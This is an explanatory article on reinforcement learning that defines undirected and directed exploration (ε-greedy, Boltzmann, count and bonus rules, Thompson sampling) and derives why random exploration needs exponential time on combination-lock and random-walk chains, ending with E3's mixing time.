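# Undirected and Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Definitions and How Their Costs Scale

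## How undirected and directed exploration are defined

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to behave from the rewards its actions bring. The standard model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has N states, k actions in each state, a probability for every state that might follow an action, and a reward at each step. The agent doesn't know the probabilities or rewards at the start. Most exploration rules work alongside a table of learned values Q(s, a), where each entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Exploitation means taking the action with the highest entry, and exploration means taking another action to find out what it does. An agent that never explores may settle permanently on a mediocre action,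 because an action it never tries keeps its initial value.

### Thrun's two families

The usual source for the two terms is Sebastian Thrun's technical report *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992), which divided exploration techniques into undirected and directed ones. Thrun describes undirected techniques as closely related to the random walk, in which an agent picks every action at random. Directed techniques memorise "exploration-specific knowledge" and use it to guide the search. Every learning agent remembers something, but Thrun's directed agents also keep a record specifically for exploration, such as a count of how often they have tried each action.

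Thrun argued that in many finite deterministic domains, the learning time of undirected exploration grows exponentially with the number of states, while a directed technique can learn the same domains in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. Later writers have not always kept this limit to certain domains. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), François-Lavet and colleagues write that undirected exploration in MDPs "scales in general exponentially with the size of the state space". Szita and Lőrincz write more cautiously in *The many faces of optimism* (2008) that exploration time under the common random rules "may scale exponentially". Their weaker claim is safer because using an undirected rule does not by itself make every environment hard to explore.

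*Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, a 1991 conference paper that Thrun wrote with Knut Moller of the University of Bonn, gives three objections to random exploration. First, it does damage wherever mistakes have bad consequences. Their example is a child who burns itself again and again because it is in its random phase. Second, it wastes time in regions that the agent already knows well. Thrun and Moller introduce the term "undirected" as part of this objection: "Exploration happens by chance and is thus undirected." Third, learning stops once the random phase ends, so the agent cannot adapt to a changing world. This last objection applies only to designs with a separate random phase, not to rules that always keep a little randomness.

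### Rules that explore by chance

The simplest undirected rule gives all k actions the same chance:

P(a | s) = 1/k

An agent that always follows this rule takes a random walk. It can still learn values from what it sees, but what it learns doesn't affect where it goes next.

ε-greedy choice mixes the random walk with exploitation. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a), and with probability ε it draws one of the k actions uniformly. If one action is clearly best, it comes up with probability 1 − ε + ε/k, and each of the others with probability ε/k. The agent stores its Q table and nothing else. A surprising reward can change the next action by changing which entry is highest, but it makes no difference to the random draw.

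Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, lets the values into the draw as well:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b in the state, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. The rule approaches the uniform rule when τ is very high and pure exploitation when τ is very low. Here too the agent stores only Q. If an action's estimate goes up, the agent takes that action more often and the others less.

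Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA the Explorer*, identify two faults in the random walk. The agent ignores what it already knows about rewards, so it keeps repeating an action with a known disastrous outcome, and it has no bias towards paths it hasn't taken. ε-greedy and Boltzmann choice partly correct the first fault but not the second. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds two practical problems. ε-greedy can lead to "dithering", in which the agent keeps switching between courses of action, and a Boltzmann agent explores equally widely in all states, however well it knows some of them.

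### Rules that keep a record

Counter-based rules store a number n(s, a), the times the agent has taken action a in state s. In the purest version, the agent takes the action with the lowest count. Each try raises that action's count, so the agent works through its options evenly, without relying on chance to try them all. Technion's lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* describe a version that counts visits to states, where the agent picks actions or sequences of actions to reach the state it has visited least. The agent then needs some idea of where its actions lead, which is one reason directed methods often include a learned model of the environment.

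Recency-based rules store the time of the last try. *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* (Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto, 2002) cites Richard Sutton's 1990 DYNA system, which adds a bonus to the reward based on how long ago the agent last tried that action in that state. An action tried a thousand times and then dropped becomes worth trying again, which would not happen under a plain count. This suits environments that change.

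Error-based rules store how wrong the agent's predictions have been, and send it where they were worst. Thrun and Moller's own method belongs here. Their agent learned a model of its world with one neural network, and a second network, the "competence map", learned to predict the first one's error. After each step the second network trained on the error just observed. It also trained on a handful of randomly generated state-action pairs with the largest possible error as the target, so that its error forecasts crept upwards for places the agent had not visited lately. The agent then looked for the action that minimised

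E = (1 − Γ) · E_explore + Γ · E_exploit

where E_exploit is the squared distance between the state the agent wants and the state it predicts, E_explore is one minus the predicted error, and Γ, between 0 and 1, shifts the weight from exploring to exploiting. Low E_explore means a large expected error, hence something to learn.

Thrun and Moller tested this on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle by either of two equally good paths. The results are averages over 20 repetitions. The purely random robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and found no path. A robot that only exploited, after a little initial randomness, crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. The directed robot crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both, and its model error fell to 0.4% of its starting value, compared with 2.5% for the random robot. The comparison is not quite even, because the random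 robot had fewer runs and never exploited, whereas the directed robot switched between exploring and exploiting. An ε-greedy robot would have been a fairer baseline, but they did not test one.

A known weakness of using prediction error to guide exploration is that the agent may keep returning to inherently noisy states, where its predictions stay bad however often it visits.

An exploration bonus turns any of these records into a number that the agent can add to a reward or a value. In UCB1, a rule for problems with a single state, the agent takes the action that maximises

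r̂(a) + √(2 log t / n(a))

where r̂(a) is the average reward of action a so far, n(a) its count and t the number of choices made in total. The second term shrinks as the agent tries the action and creeps up while it tries others, so the rule has a touch of recency in it too. For full MDPs the Technion notes give a bonus of β/√n(s, a), with β a constant. This is the rule MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, and the agent puts the bonus inside the equation with which it plans, so the pull of a little-tried action also reaches the states that lead to it. Without that kind of planning, Choshen and colleagues point out, a count, a time or an error usually values an action only for what the agent will learn one step ahead.

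### A test: on what does the exploratory choice depend?

Exploration is directed if the agent's preference among actions can change while its value estimates stay fixed and only the evidence behind them changes, such as the number of tries, the time since the last one, or the size of recent errors. If the preference stays the same, exploration is undirected. This thought experiment is more useful than a definition based on "knowledge", which is vague.

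Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, put the underlying point well. Undirected rules act on point estimates, single numbers with no error bar, and so cannot distinguish an action the agent has never tried from one it has tried extensively and found poor. Suppose an agent has three actions in one state. A looks good on ample evidence, B looks poor on ample evidence, and C looks poor because it paid nothing the one time the agent tried it. Working out what four rules would do gives this:

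| Action | Estimated value | Times tried | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 | Value plus bonus 2/√n | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 500 | 93.3% | 57.6% | 1.09 | about 92% |
| B | 0 | 500 | 3.3% | 21.2% | 0.09 | practically never |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3.3% | 21.2% | 2.00 | about 8% |

ε-greedy and Boltzmann choice treat B and C exactly alike. The bonus rule takes C at once, because its total is the highest. If C goes on paying nothing, the agent tries it three more times, by which point its bonus has fallen to 1.00, and goes back to A. (The last column assumes rewards with normal noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior.)

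Boltzmann exploration is undirected because its formula includes no measure of how little the agent knows about each action. This can confuse people because the method does use what the agent has learned, choosing actions with lower estimated reward less often.

Many deep learning agents receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward if their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, spreads its probability evenly. In a one-state problem, the best policy under this reward is the Boltzmann rule. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One is always worth 2. The other is worth 1 on average, but its top value is raised from 1 to 10 while the chance of getting it falls. The Boltzmann probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the averages. The paper concludes that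 action entropy alone "promotes undirected exploration", even though the word "bonus" suggests the directed kind. An agent rewarded for entropy over *states*, by contrast, tries to spread its visits evenly across the environment, so it needs an estimate of where it has already been, which is a record kept for exploring. Entropy terms are not always used for exploration. In a 2026 review of entropy regularisation, Taricco finds that in imitation learning they determine which of several behaviours consistent with the expert's the agent should adopt.

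Whether parameter noise counts as directed exploration depends on where the noise comes from. Some agents perturb the weights of their neural network instead of the chosen action. Guo (2019), in *Directed Exploration for Improved Sample Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as an extension of dithering with mixed results, which is a fair description if the size of the noise doesn't depend on how much data the agent has. Moerland and colleagues also randomise their network, using dropout to switch off a random part of it, but they do so to approximate a probability distribution over the weights given the data so far. Where data are plentiful, the distribution should be narrow and the random draws should agree. The two procedures look much the same in code, but the second is directed to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

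### Random and undirected are not synonyms

That second procedure is an instance of posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, draws one value per action, and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with exactly the probability, given current evidence, that the action is best. Although the rule is entirely random, C gets about one choice in twelve in the table, while B gets none. As the agent gathers evidence about C, C's distribution narrows and the exploration stops on its own.

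The literature is split on how to classify Thompson sampling. Moerland and colleagues count it as directed exploration. *Agent Spaces* (2021) lists it with ε-greedy as undirected, because its randomness is not meant to take the agent to any particular state and finds things out "through a sort of serendipity". Nishimori and colleagues give it a family of its own. The disagreement is over whether "directed" means aiming at a target or responding to the agent's own uncertainty. The second reading seems better. It fits Thrun's phrase "exploration-specific knowledge", which clearly covers a distribution that records how uncertain the agent is about each action. It also separates rules that behave differently, as B and C show. Under this reading, randomised value functions, which extend the idea to whole MDPs, are directed too.

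Nishimori and colleagues give an example in which the objective itself produces directed randomness, without an added bonus. They score a policy by the best of M draws instead of the average. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and there is a 75% chance that the second action is the good one. With one draw, the best policy always takes the second action. With two draws, the agent is most likely to take the good action at least once if it chooses the second action with probability 0.75 and the first with probability 0.25. If the agent were sure which action was good, it would have no reason to mix them.

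An undirected rule can also be made deterministic. Choshen and colleagues prove that for any random rule, there is a deterministic rule based on visit counts that takes each action as often as the random rule does in the long run, as long as the values stay fixed. At each step, the agent takes the action whose count is furthest below its due share. A deterministic ε-greedy agent of this kind technically passes the test for directed exploration, since its next action depends on the counts. But it behaves much like the random version and spends the same share of its time on hopeless, well-tested actions.

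A last group of rules uses a record to decide *how much* to explore but leaves *what* to explore to chance. The Technion notes classify an ε-greedy agent as undirected even though it sets ε to c/n(s), a constant divided by the number of visits to the state. Ishii and colleagues adjust the randomness of a Boltzmann-like rule as outcomes vary and the environment seems to change. They describe their method as mainly undirected, though it also uses an exploration bonus. This usage is sensible because, in a state with a given ε, the ε-greedy agent still treats B and C the same. The test therefore concerns the preference among actions, not the total amount of noise.

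### Some loose wordings

Undirected exploration uses more information than textbook summaries often suggest. The thesis *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes undirected strategies as ones that "do not use any information from the environment", but next to this it gives a softmax formula based on Q-values, which come from the environment. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines undirected exploration as uniform choice without regard to experience, P(a) = 1/k, and calls it ε-greedy. That definition fits only the random steps of ε-greedy, because the agent uses its experience to identify the best action on every greedy step.

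Defining directed exploration by its use of memory has the same problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes directed techniques as those that "make use of a memory of the past interactions with the environment", but a Q table is also, in a sense, a compressed memory of past rewards. It just doesn't record how many rewards went into each entry. *ExTra* (2019) comes closer, describing undirected methods as driven "almost purely by randomness with the occasional usage of estimates of utility". Optimistic initial values are an exception. If every entry of Q starts far too high and falls with each disappointing try, the values also serve as a rough record of what the agent has not yet tested, so the Technion notes list this technique among the directed methods.

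### Other meanings of "directed exploration"

Guo uses the term "directed exploration" more narrowly, to mean that the agent repeatedly commits to reaching a specific goal within a set time. In work with Emma Brunskill, he does this with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and the goal as inputs. He contrasts directed exploration with dithering, and also with optimism and bonuses, which are directed in Thrun's sense. His reason is that a small change in a bonus can change whether the agent explores. If the agent can collect a sure reward of 1 at one end of a corridor, a bonus that raises the value of the unexplored end to 1.1 will send it there, but if the bonus raises that value only to 0.9, the agent may never go. In one experiment, with a simulated robot arm pushing an object, Guo compared goals chosen from the hundred most uncertain with goals chosen at random. He counts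 both versions as directed exploration. By the test above, choosing goals at random is undirected, even if the agent's movement towards each goal is directed.

Psychologists use "directed" and "random" for two exploration strategies that they find in the same person. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, define the directed strategy as deliberately favouring the more informative option, and the random one as noisier choice, less tied to expected value or to uncertainty. They pooled data from 1,392 people who had played the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines in which each player makes four forced plays and then has either one free choice or six. When players had six, they leaned more towards the machine they had seen less often, and their choices also became noisier. This noise seems to be real randomness, because neural networks trained to predict the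 first free choice were right 81.1% of the time in the short games but 73.1% in the long ones, and giving them each player's identity or history did not close the gap. So people appear to choose more randomly when they have more future choices in which to use what they learn, which means their randomness is regulated, like that of an algorithm whose ε shrinks with visits.

### How surveys now draw the line

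Surveys of the field divide exploration methods more finely than Thrun's two families. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, repeat his distinction and then replace it with two questions: whether rewards from the environment affect the choice of exploratory actions, and whether exploratory moves rely on a memory of the space observed so far. The first question separates the random walk from ε-greedy and Boltzmann choice, all of which Thrun had grouped together. Hao and colleagues, in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), divide methods mainly into those based on uncertainty and those based on intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards the agent generates for itself for novelty, surprise or information. Both groups fall within Thrun's directed family. *SENIOR* (2025) keeps a two-way split under other names: "random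 exploration", which includes ε-greedy, action noise and parameter noise, and intrinsic motivation.

Research papers still use the terms "undirected" and "directed", mostly to describe what is wrong with the default methods. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its bonuses as a path to replacing "simple, but undirected" strategies like ε-greedy. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) defines directed exploration as guiding agents "toward uncertain or informative states", which again means responding to what the agent does not know. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that standard deep learning agents still rely on "largely undirected" exploration through ε-greedy, stochastic policies or injected noise.

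## Why undirected exploration can take exponential time

The standard example of an environment that is hard to solve by chance is the combination lock, a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward, every other action returns it to the start, and the only reward is at the end. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the construction back at least to a 1993 paper by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons. As with a real lock, nine correct moves out of ten earn no more than none. But the agent can see which state it has reached, whereas someone opening a real lock can't tell that the first three digits are right. An agent that kept a record could use that information, but an undirected agent discards it.

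### How long a random walk takes to open the lock

Suppose there are two actions, the agent picks each with probability 1/2, and the reward comes after n correct moves in a row. Write E_n for the expected number of steps this takes. To make n correct moves in a row the agent must first make n − 1, which takes E_(n−1) steps on average. Then it takes one more step. Half the time that step is right and the agent has finished. The other half, it lands back at the start with everything to do again:

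E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + ½ · E_n

Rearranging gives E_n = 2E_(n−1) + 2. Since E_0 = 0, the sequence runs 2, 6, 14, 30, and in general

E_n = 2^(n+1) − 2

Ten correct moves in a row take 2,046 steps on average, and twenty take 2,097,150. A chain with n forward moves has N = n + 1 states, so the expected time is 2^N − 2, and each extra state roughly doubles it. With k actions per state, the expected time is (k^N − k)/(k − 1) by the same argument. With four actions per state, ten correct moves in a row take about 1.4 million steps.

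Most runs are long, so the high average isn't due to a few very unlucky ones. For the agent to open the lock at a given step, its last n moves must all have been right, which has probability at most 1/2^n. The chance of opening it within t steps is therefore at most t/2^n. If the lock needs 40 moves, an agent that wanders for a million steps has less than one chance in a million of seeing the reward.

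An agent that writes down in a notebook what each action did in each state needs far fewer steps. It tries an untried action whenever it meets one and never repeats an action that sent it back to the start. In the worst case, it guesses wrong first in every state, and after each wrong move it has to walk out to that state again. For n = 20, the failed trips take 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 steps and the successful trip takes 20, for a total of 230. This relies on the lock being deterministic, so that one try is enough to learn what an action does. The lock is therefore a fairly easy problem, and the two million steps are due to the random walk.

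*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the lock with bandits, which are problems with a single state. In a bandit, the regret of ε-greedy, meaning the reward it misses compared with the best policy, grows as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, while better rules achieve the square root. On a lock its performance is "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal". A bandit agent has only k actions to test and receives a reward for each one, while a lock has k^n possible sequences of n actions and the reward shows only whether a whole sequence is correct. An agent that doesn't adjust its exploration to what it has seen must therefore guess the whole sequence correctly in a single attempt.

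### Why ε-greedy does no better

ε-greedy agents learn, so one might expect them to beat a random walk. Until the first reward arrives, though, they have nothing to learn from. Take Q-learning, the most common way to fill in the table of values. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b))

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ a discount on later rewards. If the table starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the right-hand side is zero too. The table stays blank however long the agent wanders, and all actions tie for best.

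If the program breaks ties at random, its greedy steps are as random as its exploratory ones. In the lock that *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses, zero-initialised ε-greedy takes each of the two actions with probability 1/2 until it first receives the reward, whatever ε is. Boltzmann exploration does the same, because it gives actions with equal values equal probabilities.

Many programs instead break ties by taking the first action on the list. If that action is wrong, the agent moves forward only when it explores and randomly picks the right action, which has probability ε/k. The Technion notes use this case as their example of exponential convergence time. If the probability of moving forward is p, the expected time to open the lock is (1/p^n − 1)/(1 − p). With two actions and ε = 0.1, p is 0.05. The table lists the expected number of steps for both ways of breaking ties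 and the maximum number for the agent with a notebook.

| Correct moves needed | Ties broken at random | Ties broken towards the wrong action, ε = 0.1 | Agent with a notebook, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 3.4 million | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 230 |
| 40 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^52 | 860 |

If the tie-break happens to favour the right action, ε-greedy goes almost straight to the reward, but only because of how the actions happened to be numbered. For any fixed tie-break, swapping the action labels gives another lock on which the same program does badly.

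After first finding the reward, the agent still has to learn the rest of the path. One-step Q-learning updates only the Q-value for the action just taken, so the agent learns only the last move from its first success. It must then reach the second-to-last state by chance before it learns the move into the last state, and so on back to the start. Each stage takes about half as long as the one before, so learning the whole path takes roughly twice as long as first finding the reward.

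Undirected exploration can take exponential time even when an agent generalises between states instead of storing a separate value for each in a table. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows this for agents that fit values as weighted sums of a few features. On its example chain, ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents lose an amount of reward that grows exponentially with the number of states, whatever features they use. Until an agent finds the first reward, every reward in its data is zero, so it has nothing to generalise from.

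*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) studied the problem with agents that see the state only as pixels. Each episode (one attempt, after which the agent starts again) on a chain of N states lasted N + 9 steps, and an agent counted as successful after one hundred episodes with the best possible reward. The paper gives a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected learning time of what it calls shallow exploration strategies, which don't plan several steps ahead in order to learn something. The bound is small for short chains but exceeds the experiment's limit of 2,000 episodes at N = 22. Of the agents tested, only bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several estimates of the values and acts on one at a time, handled long chains well. A variant that drew a new estimate at every step, instead of keeping one, did not.

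Exponential exploration time is consistent with the convergence theorems for Q-learning. *The many faces of optimism* notes that Q-learning with persistent random exploration converges to the optimal values with probability 1, because the agent eventually follows every possible path many times. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

### Langford's theorem

In an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Thrun's report, *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, John Langford shows more generally that in some MDPs, with probability at least 1/2, ε-greedy needs on the order of k^N explorations to find a near-optimal policy. (Langford writes k^N as A^S, and calls the rule β-greedy because he uses ε for the accuracy of the policy.) His proof uses a combination lock, which he calls a key lock. The growth rate matches the one derived above because, for a fixed number of actions,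 (k^N − k)/(k − 1) is a constant multiple of k^N, apart from a small term.

The theorem is an existence result. It shows that no polynomial in N and k can bound ε-greedy's exploration time in every MDP, but it doesn't establish how common the hard MDPs are.

Langford's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, use the same lock to show that any algorithm with a guarantee like that of E3, the first of the polynomial-time algorithms, must explore for at least on the order of T · N · k steps, where T is the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent's reward counts. Some exploration is therefore unavoidable for these algorithms, but this minimum grows only polynomially.

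*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on how many episodes ε-greedy can need in other environments. The paper studies "myopic" exploration, its term for undirected rules such as ε-greedy and softmax. For each estimate the agent might hold, it defines a myopic exploration gap, α, which is large when random deviations from the agent's current policy often lead to something better. The bound grows as 1/α². In the worst case for ε-greedy, α shrinks to (ε/k)^(T/2) times the reward the agent is missing, so 1/α² contains the factor (k/ε)^T.

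To see where that factor comes from, suppose the best policy differs from the current one at each of the T steps in an episode. To see what the best policy earns, the agent must draw a random action at every step and get the right one each time, which has probability (ε/k)^T. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and ten steps, 1/α² includes a factor of 20^10, or about 10^13, which is the size of the corresponding entry in the table. Judged by the exponential factor alone, a lock with an unlucky tie-break is therefore about the worst case for ε-greedy. For softmax, the analogous factor is (k · e^β)^T, where β is the inverse of the temperature, so lowering the temperature makes the worst case worse.

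### Whitehead's random walk

A single mistake in the lock sends the agent all the way back, so the example might seem contrived. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, had already analysed a world where a mistake usually loses the agent only one step. That paper contains no combination lock, although later accounts often credit Whitehead with one.

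He assumed that actions are deterministic, that the agent can undo every action with another, and that the only reward comes on entering a goal state. He also assumed that every interior state offers the same mix of actions that move the agent one step closer to the goal, move it one step further away, or leave its distance unchanged. The depth of the space, D, is the greatest possible distance from the goal. At distance D, the actions that would otherwise move the agent further away leave its distance unchanged.

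A zero-initialised Q-learner in such a world acts at random until it first reaches the goal, for the reason already given. If every step carried a penalty, the Q-values would change before the first reward and this argument would fail. Every interior state offers the same mix of actions, so only the distance to the goal matters and the search reduces to a random walk on a line.

Let P+ be the probability that a random action leads outward and P− the probability that it leads inward, and suppose for now that no interior action leaves the distance unchanged. Let h_j be the expected number of steps to get from distance j to distance j − 1. The agent takes one step. With probability P− it has arrived. With probability P+ it is now at distance j + 1 and must first come back to j, which takes h_(j+1) steps, and then start over, which takes h_j:

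h_j = 1 + P+ · (h_(j+1) + h_j)

Since 1 − P+ = P−, this becomes

h_j = 1/P− + (P+/P−) · h_(j+1)

At the outer edge the agent simply waits for an inward move, so h_D = 1/P−. Working back from the edge, and writing r for the ratio P+/P−, gives

h_j = (r^(D−j+1) − 1) / (P+ − P−)

whenever P+ and P− differ. When they are equal, h_j = 2(D − j + 1). The expected time to reach the goal from distance i is h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_i. If some actions do leave the distance unchanged, and they make up a fraction P= of the total, the time is longer by a factor of 1/(1 − P=), because the walk stands still that often.

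The expected numbers of steps from distance 10 are:

| P+ | Depth 50 | Depth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 0.51 | about 2,600 | about 22,500 |
| 0.55 | about 1.1 million | about 2.5 × 10^10 |

The agent always starts ten steps from the goal, and only the amount of space behind it changes. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the time at P+ = 0.5, but multiplies it by more than twenty thousand at P+ = 0.55. An agent that moves outward more often than inward spends most of its time near the far edge, and it reaches the goal only after a long and unlikely run of mostly inward steps.

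At 0.51, the time is 22,500 steps at depth 100, which is still feasible in a simulator, and it reaches 69 million at a depth of about 300. Whitehead's remark that the time diverges quickly even at 0.51 is therefore true at large depths. The time depends heavily on how far the outward actions outnumber the inward ones, and in many tasks they do so by a wide margin. Whitehead gives the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most of the actions available at any moment are useless or a step backwards.

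*Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a test environment of this kind, a chain called Consecutive Crossroad Traps. In every state, one action moves the agent a step forward and three move it a step back, so P+ is 0.75 and r is 3. By the recursion above, an uninterrupted random walk from the far end takes on average 716 steps at depth 5, about 177,000 at depth 10 and about 10.5 billion at depth 20, assuming that a backward step from the first state leaves the agent there. The paper calls depth 5 "very easy" and depth 20 hard, which is about right. A lock with four actions and 20 moves would take about 1.5 trillion steps. Moving the agent back one step after a mistake, instead of all the way to the start, lowers the base of the exponential from 4 to 3, but the growth is still exponential.

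The same paper has a lock in which every action moves the agent one step forward, but at each step two of the four actions put it on a path from which it can't reach the reward. A random policy then earns any reward with probability (1/2)^(d+1), where d is the depth, or in about one episode in two million at d = 20.

Whitehead's own remedy was a critic that watches the agent and tells it, on some fraction of its steps, whether its last action was right. He showed that the search time then grows at most in proportion to D · N · k divided by that fraction. He was less hopeful about giving the agent a learned model of its world, which he thought "useless during that first crucial trial", before the agent has found any reward. That is correct if the agent uses the model only to plan routes to known rewards, but the directed algorithms also use a model to plan routes to actions they haven't tried.

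### Exponential in what?

Whitehead showed that the time grows exponentially with the *depth* of the space, D, when P+ is above one half. Thrun's claim and Langford's theorem concern the *number of states*, N. On a chain, the two measures are equivalent because N = D + 1, but in other spaces the number of states can be much larger than the depth.

Suppose the number of states grows as D^d, as it does in a d-dimensional grid. Then the depth is about N^(1/d), and the search time grows as r to the power N^(1/d). Whitehead calls this "moderately exponential". It outgrows every polynomial in N eventually, but it can take a long while to do so. Take about 10,000 states, a start ten steps from the goal, and P+ = 0.55:

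| Shape of the space | Depth | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10,000 | about 10^873 |
| N = D² | 100 | about 2.5 × 10^10 |
| N = D³ | 22 | about 3,800 |

In the last row, the random walk reaches the goal in fewer steps than there are states. The table also favors Whitehead's argument in one respect. On an ordinary grid with one action per direction, most states have as many moves toward the goal as away from it, so P+ exceeds one half only if the space has extra actions that lead away from the goal.

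In a space that widens faster than any polynomial, search time can be exponential in depth but only linear in the number of states. One example is a tree with the goal at the root, where each state has one action leading towards the root and two leading away. Here P+ is 2/3 and r is 2, so the time from the outermost level grows as 2^D, but the number of states also doubles with every level. Summing the recursion gives about three steps per state, so a directed agent that had to visit every state would gain little.

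Whitehead expected a child who combines building blocks at random to need time exponential in the number of blocks. That is plausible, but the number of ways to combine the blocks also grows very quickly as blocks are added, so the example alone does not show that the time is exponential in the number of states. For that, the state space must be long and thin, and its actions must lead away from the goal more easily than towards it. The combination lock has both properties in their purest form.

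Exploration time can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the number of states stays fixed. The lock in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* consists of one special state and some others, though two states would be enough. The agent starts each episode in the special state and stays there only while it chooses the one good action. It must do so for the first half of the episode, T/2 steps, to earn anything in the second half. A random agent manages this with probability at most k^(−T/2), so Q-learning with ε-greedy needs on the order of k^(T/2) episodes. In all the bad cases, the agent must get a long run of choices right before it receives any sign that it is doing well, and a chain of states is one way to create that difficulty.

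### Vanishing gradients on a chain

Many agents adjust their behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. A policy-gradient method, whose exploration is undirected, calculates how the expected reward would change if each action became slightly more likely, then shifts the probabilities to increase that reward.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that these methods also fail on a chain, even without sampling error. The chain has H + 2 states and four actions, with a reward only at the far end, and the discount factor is H/(H + 1). If the agent chooses the forward action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). The same bound holds for higher derivatives, up to an order that grows roughly as H/log H. Yet the policy's value is below the optimum by at least about (H + 1)/8.

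At H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10^−119, while the policy earns at least 125 units of reward less than the optimal one. Adding a gradient this small to probabilities stored to sixteen digits would not change them. The constants in the proof are loose, and with natural logarithms the bound covers the ordinary gradient only for chains of about H = 560 or longer.

The cause is visible in the formula for the gradient. The derivative with respect to the probability of action a in state s is

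d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the share of time, discounted, that the agent spends in s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a there and then following the current policy. Near the start of the chain, the agent visits often, but Q is tiny because it will almost never get from there to the reward. Near the end Q is large, but the agent is almost never there. Their product is small everywhere. Seen from the gradient alone, a policy that has no idea where the reward is looks just like a policy that has nothing left to improve.

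In this calculation, the policy barely changes even with the *exact* gradient. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from episodes it has played, and if none of them reached the reward, the estimate is zero. The condition on the starting policy can be met for any policy fixed in advance. At least one of the four actions in each state has a probability of 1/4 or less, and the chain can be built so that this action leads forward.

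Changing where episodes begin would remove much of the difficulty. The paper proves a polynomial bound for gradient ascent if the starting states cover those a good policy visits. On a chain, starting in a uniformly random state would be enough, because some episodes would then begin next to the reward and the agent could learn the route backward from there. Outside a simulator, however, designers often can't start the agent in any state they like.

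The paper also notes that its lower bound isn't "information theoretic", meaning that it doesn't apply to every algorithm. E3, R-max and several later methods need only a polynomial number of samples on the same chain.

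## How E3 reaches polynomial time by an explicit choice

E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) is a learning algorithm in which an agent models the states it has tried thoroughly, then uses the model to plan a route either to reward or to somewhere new. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that in any MDP the agent comes close to the best achievable reward after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. They first presented the algorithm in a 1998 conference paper with the same title. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs, such as the convergence theorem for Q-learning, were asymptotic and put no limit on how long learning takes. Fiechter's 1994 result, the closest earlier one, assumed the agent could reset to a starting state at any time. E3 learns from one unbroken run of experience, without resets.

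### The mixing time

Any guarantee about learning speed has to allow for the time a good policy needs to approach its long-run average reward. In Kearns and Singh's example, an environment has two states and a single action. State 0 gives no reward, and at each step the agent moves from it to state 1 with a small probability p. Once in state 1, the agent stays there and receives a reward R at every step. Its average reward approaches R per step in the long run, but it takes 1/p steps on average to reach state 1. With only one action there is nothing to learn, so no algorithm can shorten the wait. If p = 0.01, the agent's expected average reward is 37% of R over the first 100 steps and 90% of R over the first 1,000.

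The ε-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest T such that, from any starting state, the expected average reward over T or more steps is within ε of the policy's long-run average. (From here on, ε is the agent's target accuracy, not the ε of ε-greedy.) With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the mixing time in the example is about 1,000 steps. The more usual definition requires the probability of being in each state to settle. Kearns and Singh avoid it because a policy can quickly reach a group of equally rewarding states but take far longer to become equally likely to be in each of them, and that delay doesn't affect the reward.

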